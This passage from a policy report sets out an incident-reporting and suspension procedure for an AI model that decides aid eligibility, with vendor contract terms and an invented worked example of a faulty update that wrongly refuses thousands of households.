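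The California report therefore also discusses hybrid designs, in which some parties must report and others may. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. They treat enforcement as one of seven design choices, which also include who receives a report, whether the reporter is anonymous and what happens afterwards. This is useful because a mandatory scheme can still fail if nobody acts on the reports it collects.

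A hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting also seems right for aid. The agency and its vendor should have to report any incident that meets a fixed trigger, since they have the most information and the most to lose. Clerks, partner staff and families should be free to report anything, anonymously if they wish. No law requires most agencies to report these incidents, but a donor can make reporting a condition of the grant, ideally with no-fault protection, and the agency can require it in the vendor's contract.

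### The procedure

The procedure below is for a model used to help decide who gets aid. The deadlines are judgements, not legal requirements. The 72-hour limit matches the limit in New York and the EU for reporting data breaches to a regulator.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Any of these opens an incident: five complaints within seven days about the same wrong fact; ten or more wrong refusals in a random check of 200, which staff carry out within 30 days of every round; a credible warning from staff, an auditor, an outside researcher or the vendor |
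| Owner | A named manager who did not choose or build the model, with a named deputy |
| Power to suspend | The owner can stop the model from refusing anyone, without asking headquarters, the donor or the vendor. If the owner makes no decision within 24 hours, the suspension is automatic. A community committee can also require it |
| Records | Within 24 hours, staff copy the facts the model used, the scores, the cut-off, the model version and the complaint log |
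| Notice to affected people | Within 72 hours of the trigger, to everyone whose refusal may be wrong, with the date of the next message |
| Notice to the donor | On the same day, with a first estimate of what repair may cost |
| Public summary | Within 30 days, giving the cause, the number of people affected as a range, and what is still unknown |
| Shared record | Within 60 days, naming the product, version, fault and number of decisions, but no families. Other customers get a private warning as soon as the fault is confirmed |
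| Review date | 90 days after the trigger and again after a year, led by someone outside the programme |

A trigger has to catch real faults without going off constantly. If only 2% of refusals were wrong, a check of 200 refusals would find ten or more errors less than 1% of the time. The threshold for complaints can be as low as five because the rule counts only complaints about the same fact, such as the number of children. If it also counted general complaints about being refused, it would go off every week.

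Suspending the model must not stop the aid. The agency should keep paying families the model has already accepted, and staff should decide new applications in a simpler way, perhaps with a short paper checklist. The agency has to prepare this fallback in advance, because the model's owner will hesitate to suspend it without one. With a fallback in place, a false alarm would only slow decisions for a few days. The suspension should be automatic because a manager under pressure to finish a distribution can easily find a reason to delay it.

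The procedure should include a page for partner organisations. WFP's limits on what partners may tell families about a data breach would probably also apply to a faulty model, so an agency and its partners should agree on a draft notice before the programme starts. A local charity with ten staff could not run the whole procedure alone, so the agency that pays it should provide the owner and the home visits.

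### What the vendor has to agree to

Much of the procedure depends on the vendor, and an agency has most influence before it signs the contract. McElhinney and colleagues list audit rights, notice of changes to the model, ownership of data and a way to leave as terms to settle with suppliers. For a scoring model, the contract should say that the vendor will:

- give 30 days' notice of any change to the model or the way it reads data, and let the agency test the change or refuse it;
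- tell the agency within 72 hours about a fault that it finds at any other customer;
- keep every version that made real decisions for two years, in a form that the agency can run again;
- leave the system unchanged after an incident until the agency has copied it;
- release logs to an investigator named in the contract, and allow audits during the contract and for two years afterwards;
- let the agency name the product in its public summary and shared record;
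- pay part of the cost of repair if its own change caused the harm;
- return the agency's data in a usable form when the contract ends.

Thirty days is too long to wait for an urgent security fix, so the vendor should be able to install one immediately if it gives notice the same day. The rule against altering the system matters because repairing a fault can destroy the evidence of which families it harmed. Article 73 similarly requires a provider to inform the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

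Agency staff can check whether the vendor is following this rule by running the same 50 refusals through the model every morning during a suspension and comparing the scores with the originals. If the vendor had quietly repaired a fault that affected 3,500 of 20,000 refusals, about nine of the 50 would change from refused to accepted.

A small charity is unlikely to get these terms from a large AI company, which sells the same product to thousands of customers. Several agencies could negotiate one contract together, or a donor could insist on the terms for everyone it funds. An agency could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where no vendor can change it without the agency's knowledge, though the agency would need staff who can maintain and secure it. If none of this is possible, the agency should not let the model refuse anyone. The agency could still use the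 model for less risky work, such as drafting letters that staff check.

### The procedure in use

Suppose the invented agency sends all 20,000 refusals on Monday 1 March 2027. It pays accepted families $50 on the first of each month. Each refusal message gives the number of children the program counted. In February the vendor had announced an update that would "improve data quality", and the agency allowed it. Nobody noticed that the program now ignored children without birth certificates. The update and mistakes in the registration data led the model to wrongly refuse 4,000 households.

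| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The agency sends the refusals by text message |
| 2 March | 1 | A mother calls to say that the message counts one child and she has five. Her registration record lists all five |
| 4 March | 3 | The fifth complaint about missing children arrives, and the owner opens an incident |
| 5 March | 4 | The owner suspends the model. Staff copy the records and tell the vendor |
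| 6 March | 5 | The agency sends a notice to all 20,000 families and informs the donor |
| 8–9 March | 7–8 | Twenty teams visit 200 refused households chosen at random. They find 40 wrong refusals, 30 of them caused by the missing children |
| 10 March | 9 | The vendor confirms the cause and warns its other customers |
| 15 March | 14 | The agency runs a corrected version on the stored facts. It accepts 3,500 of the refused households |
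| 16–17 March | 15–16 | The teams visit 200 of the other 16,500 and find 12 more wrong refusals |
| 18 March | 17 | The teams start to visit the 3,500. Other refused families can correct their records with a clerk |
| 1 April | 31 | The agency pays the 3,500 families for March and April, and publishes its summary |
| 3 May | 63 | The agency completes the shared record |
| 5 May | 65 | The visits end. Staff have confirmed that 3,000 of the 3,500 qualify |
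| 2 June | 93 | At the first review, the agency has reinstated 700 more families who corrected their records |

The hardest decision, in the second half of March, is whether to pay families before checking that they qualify. The 20 teams can visit 100 households a day, so checking all 3,500 takes 35 working days. If the agency waited for the visits, some families would get nothing until May. If it pays first, 500 families who don't qualify receive $100 each, which costs $50,000. Paying first is better here, because six out of seven of these families are owed the money and have already missed a month. The agency should stop later payments to families who turn out not to qualify, but it should not ask them to return what they have spent.

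With 80,000 accepted households, the programme costs $48 million a year, so a reserve of 1% would hold $480,000. The payments on 1 April use $350,000 of that, leaving too little for the next round on 1 May. Paying all 4,000 wrongly refused households for a full year would cost $2.4 million, or 5% of the budget. The donor therefore has to decide by the end of April whether to add money, so the notice of 6 March needs at least a rough cost estimate. If the donor refuses, the agency may have to pay all 84,000 families slightly less and tell them why.

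The second set of visits also narrows the first estimate of 2,900 to 5,100 wrong refusals. By May the agency knows of 3,000, and from the 12 further errors it estimates roughly 450 to 1,500 more, for a total of about 3,450 to 4,500. By 2 June it has reinstated 3,700 families, or at least 82% of those it wrongly refused. It can publish that figure and keep looking for the rest.

If this were a state-funded scheme in Greece in March 2028, the EU's deadlines would apply alongside the agency's own. Once the agency identified a serious incident, it would have to tell the vendor immediately, and then the Greek authorities. The vendor's report would be due within 15 days of the trigger, by 19 March. By then the agency would know the cause and have a good estimate of the number of people affected. The vendor could send an incomplete report first if it needed more time.

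### Two points where it could fail

Hotline clerks may not recognise a complaint about a wrong fact. If they record the mother's call of 2 March as an "eligibility question" and read her the standard answer, the owner never learns of the fifth complaint, and the model stays in use until the compulsory random check at the end of March. That check would reveal the hotline's mistake as well as the model's fault, because staff can ask the 40 wrongly refused families whether they had called. If one in 20 wrongly refused families complains, about two would say yes, and the log should list their calls as complaints about a wrong fact.

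Two calls are not much evidence, and the log doesn't show calls that staff failed to record, so the agency should also test the hotline directly. Each month, volunteers who speak the local languages could make ten calls about an invented family whose record contains a mistake. If staff log only four of the calls correctly, the agency needs a simpler form or better training.

The procedure could also fail on 1 April, when the payment system records money as sent to 3,500 families. Some families may have lost the SIM card that receives the money, and dishonest staff may have registered cards that families never held, as happened in South Kivu. The teams already visiting households would discover this quickly if they also asked whether the money had arrived. If 10 of the 100 households visited on 2 April had received nothing, the agency would have reason to suspect that hundreds of payments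 had not reached families.

The teams will have visited about 1,000 families before the payment, and someone has to contact them again. An outside monitor should make these calls, since people inside the agency may have taken the money. Families without a working phone need another visit, and their cases should stay open until then, even if this makes the figures at the June review look worse.
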